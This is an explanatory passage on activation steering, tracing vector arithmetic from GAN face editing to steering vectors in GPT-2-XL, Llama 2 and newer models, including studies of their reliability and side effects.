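The dot product of two attribute vectors is the same whichever attribute is edited, but the side effects can differ, so it is an imperfect guide to what an edit will do. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that adding glasses to Progressive GAN faces made them look much older, while making faces older hardly affected the glasses score.

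Perpendicular directions do not guarantee independent edits either. StyleGAN, a later generator, first converts z into a second latent vector, w. In the space of w vectors, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that also added glasses, although it was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction. Its projection onto the glasses direction was close to zero, so subtracting that projection left the glasses in place.

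## From image models to steering vectors in language models

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, cite both Larsen and colleagues and White for the smile direction. They first described their method, activation addition, in a May 2023 online post about GPT-2-XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The post reprints a row of faces from White's paper in which a man's smile widens as more of the smile vector is added, and credits Larsen and colleagues with a similar algebraic approach.

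The post also quotes White on balancing. Alex Turner, who led the project, took White's balanced vectors as evidence that steering could be narrowly targeted. He expected a niceness vector to leave other behaviour unchanged if niceness was the only consistent difference between the prompts used to compute it, and if the model represented niceness separately from other traits at the layer where the vector is added.

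So the team knew the image work and saw the resemblance, but this doesn't show that they got the method from it. The post credits Turner with the idea and treats the image papers as related work, and two other pieces of research use techniques closer to activation addition.

In "Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models" (2022), Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters looked for vectors that would make a small GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence when added to its residual stream. They froze the model's weights and found each vector by gradient descent, the optimization method that also trains networks. The model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly. Adding and subtracting these vectors also changed the sentiment of a sentence, but every new vector required its own search.

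The other is the team's earlier work on a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The researchers took the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without it. Since the two mazes differ only in the cheese, everything else cancels, as in White's pairs of sharp and blurred photographs. When the researchers subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations as the network ran, the mouse ignored the cheese. A "top-right vector" drew the mouse to that corner, and both vectors still worked when applied together.

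Turner's team argued that a vector found by simple subtraction reveals more about a model than an optimized one, because it can work only if the model already represents the concept in a roughly linear way. This is a fair point, but the team also tried different prompts, layers and strengths by hand and mostly showed the combinations that worked.

### "Love" minus "Hate"

To make GPT-2-XL's text more loving, the researchers did the following:

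1. They ran the model on the prompt "Love" and stored the residual stream just before layer 6 of 48. At each token position, this is a vector of 1,600 numbers.
2. They did the same with "Hate", padding the shorter prompt so that both had the same number of tokens.
3. They subtracted the "Hate" vectors from the "Love" vectors, position by position, to get the steering vector.
4. They multiplied the steering vector by 5.
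5. They ran the model on a new prompt, "I hate you because", added the result to the first few positions just before layer 6, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.

In symbols, the new activations are

h′ = h + c (h₊ − h₋)

where h comes from the new prompt, h₊ from "Love" and h₋ from "Hate", and c is the strength, here 5. Without steering, the model continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With steering, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers picked the most striking of three pairs of continuations for each such example.

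Both prompts begin with the same start marker, so their difference at that position is zero and the vector changes only the next position or two. The rest of the new prompt reaches layer 6 unchanged. By contrast, editing a face's latent vector changes the generator's only input.

Vector length also matters less in GPT-2 than in the image models, because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. At strength 10, the vector "Anger" − "Calm" is nearly ten times as long as the stream it is added to, and the text still made sense. But rescaling shrinks the original content along with the vector, so the steering vector makes up roughly ten elevenths of the later layers' input at the altered positions. Some vectors also made the text unreadable at high strength. A wedding vector did so at strength 100, while the anger vector left the text readable at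 strength 2,000, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

They ran two controls with the anger vector. A random vector of the same length made no visible difference to the text, so the direction matters. Adding only the difference between the initial word embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 also had little effect. This suggests that activation addition is more than word arithmetic inside a larger model, because most of the effect depends on what the first 20 layers compute from the words. Part of the gap is due to length, since embeddings are short compared with the residual stream at layer 20. But a vector taken just before layer 2 and scaled up to the usual length still produced less anger than the normal one.

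The subtraction's contribution is less clear. The team found that adding "Love" alone worked badly, even at strength 10. When a reader of the post compared the two versions blind at strength 5, "Love" alone gave the more loving text 15 times and "Love" − "Hate" 12 times.

### Side effects, failures and benchmarks

To look for side effects, the team computed a vector from the word "weddings" minus a blank space and added it before layer 16. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on sentences about the wedding industry and on unrelated sentences about shipping. Steering multiplied the perplexity of the wedding sentences by 0.875 and that of the shipping sentences by 0.994. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132, so the vector was slightly more effective than the extra word and, unlike the word, did not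 make predictions of the shipping sentences worse.

The effect of a steering vector depends heavily on the layer where it is added. When Turner and colleagues counted wedding words in the model's own writing, layer 6 worked best, with over 90% of continuations mentioning weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. But in the perplexity test, adding the vector anywhere before layer 9, including at layer 6, made the model noticeably worse at predicting the shipping sentences. The wedding vector hardly changed the model's answers to a large set of factual questions, but a result from one topic vector is weak evidence about vectors for character traits.

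Some vectors failed. The team spent about an hour looking for one that would make GPT-2-XL write in French. With "Je m'appelle" − "My name is", the model wrote English sentences that used "appelle" as a noun for a mare or a donkey. The choice of prompts may have been the problem. A reader combined 56 differences made from sentences that switch from English to French partway through, and got the small GPT-2 to write something like French. The output was mostly nonsense, but so is the French this model writes without steering.

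The October 2024 version of the paper adds benchmarks on newer models and claims state-of-the-art results for making text less toxic and for turning negative film reviews positive. The sentiment claim depends on comparing results from different models. With Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, steering raised the share of negative reviews that received a positive continuation from 42% to 67%, the highest figure in the comparison. With OPT, an older Meta model, steering raised it from 45% to 56%, while a rival method called PREADD reached 62%, though with much less fluent text. PREADD also led by a wide margin in turning positive reviews negative. The toxicity claim holds on a single model, OPT, where steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, compared with 0.122 for the best rival.

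### Back to averaging

A vector from a single pair of prompts includes every accidental difference between them, just like a smile vector made from two faces. Nina Panickssery and colleagues went back to averaging in "Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" (2023). For each trait they used hundreds of multiple-choice questions. One question about patience offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait and once by the other letter, and recorded the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

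s = (1/N) Σ (activation with the trait's answer − activation with the other answer)

This equals the mean of one group minus the mean of the other, the formula Larsen and colleagues used for faces. Each question appears once in each group, so its subject and wording largely cancel out.

The answer letters need to be balanced, so that the trait's answer is A as often as B. Suppose the trait's answer is A in a share p of the questions, and let d be the difference between the activations for "A" and "B". If these effects add linearly, the average contains (2p − 1)d in addition to the trait direction. If A is the trait's answer 70% of the time, the vector contains 0.4d and pushes the model towards answering A whatever the question. When p = ½, this term is zero, just as balancing removed the male direction from White's smile vector.

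Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards, in two sizes of Llama 2. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), steering shifted both multiple-choice answers and free-form text, and worked best in the middle layers. At moderate strength, it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most a few percentage points. High strengths made the writing worse, and the effects varied by behaviour.

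### GANs and the linear representation hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which made the term "linear representation hypothesis" common, lists five groups of findings that motivate its view of features as directions. One of them is vector arithmetic in GANs, which the paper covers in one sentence with one example citation. Its later explanation of what a direction is uses word vectors and single neurons as examples.

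Their main argument is that most of the computation in a neural network consists of linear operations, and that a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is stored as a direction. This argument does not depend on GANs either, so the hypothesis would be about as well supported without the sentence on GANs.

The paper also suggests a cause of entanglement that White's balancing could not remove, because it comes from how the network packs its features rather than from the choice of examples. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store more features than they had dimensions, which they call superposition. In one case, a network arranged five features in two dimensions as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. Since the cosine of 72° is 0.31, adding one unit of a feature also raises the reading for each of its two neighbours by 0.31. A network can filter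 out such small errors as long as few features are active at once. A large model has far more dimensions, so the overlaps can be much smaller, but a strong steering vector would amplify the errors they cause.

Some features are not directions. Lee and colleagues' survey lists several counterexamples, including days of the week, which lie on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. No vector can represent "one day later" on a circle, because adding it seven times would have to lead back to the same day, which only the zero vector does. For the same reason, no vector can represent "opposite of", which must lead back to the start when applied twice.

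Whether a representation looks linear can also depend on how researchers define the feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from those of the opponent. Linearity also varies between relations. Other models represented the step from a country to its capital linearly but not the step from a company to its chief executive, possibly because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in training texts.

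According to Lee and colleagues, anyone making a claim about linearity should name the model, layer, feature and dataset, and specify which of two things they mean. The first is that a linear formula can read the feature from the activations to within a stated error. The second is that the model uses this representation, so that changing it changes the output accordingly. A classifier that detects sentiment supports only the first claim. Steering can support the second, which is its main contribution to the debate. The "Love" − "Hate" results are evidence that GPT-2-XL uses such a direction at layer 6 on the prompts tested, but they don't show whether the same is true of other traits, layers or models.

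### How often steering fails

A steering vector can work on average and still fail in many cases. Braun tested contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the personality and behaviour of AI assistants, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Braun computed each vector from 250 questions, tested it on another 500, and measured how much steering raised the model's score for the answer that shows the trait relative to its score for the other answer.

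Braun also tried seven types of prompts for producing the vectors, some with added instructions or worked examples. All seven raised the average score, and none was clearly the best. But steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the prompts. For individual traits, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. For the six traits that responded best, the average change multiplied the odds of the intended answer by roughly 8 to 23. For the six that responded worst, steering had the opposite effect on about half the questions, as one would expect from a vector unrelated to the trait. These shares include even tiny shifts, many of which would not change the model's answer.

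More examples would probably not help much. For most traits, a vector from 150 questions already pointed almost the same way as one from 500. Steering tended to work better for traits where the differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their average, the steering vector, is short. For the traits that responded best, a typical single difference was about twice as long as the average, and for the worst it was more than four times as long. These ratios correspond to typical angles of about 60° and more than 75° between a single difference and the steering vector.

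Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that some traits have no single direction that fits all questions. The evidence is a correlation across 36 traits in one model from 2023, so it supports this explanation without proving it. Vectors from different prompt styles tended to succeed and fail on the same traits, even though some pairs for the same trait were almost at right angles. A trait may have several directions that work, or traits may differ in how easily any vector can change them.

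### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Tests of steering often measure only a few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench, a benchmark with 500 steering targets, checks only whether the model still follows instructions and writes fluently. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured many more. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and taking initiative, in two Gemma 3 models from Google and one Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

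The researchers applied each of these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the vector-behaviour pairs they tested showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 per vector. Most were modest, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the largest exceeded one point. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

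This is far from the narrow targeting Turner hoped for, though the side effects follow a pattern. About 64% of their variation lay along a single line from brief answers to elaborate ones. For example, a vector for initiative also tends to produce longer explanations. Some of this may reflect the choice of prompts, since examples of an assistant showing initiative are likely to be wordier, much as CelebA's smiling faces were more often female. But answer length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

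Balanced prompts would not make the side effects symmetrical either. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The angle between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict these cases, just as it could not explain why adding glasses to a face aged it more than ageing a face added glasses. Overall, the similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

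Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector changes as it passes through the next few layers, using only text that the model had written without steering. They then checked which behaviours the changed vector would raise or lower. For the larger side effects, they predicted the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time.
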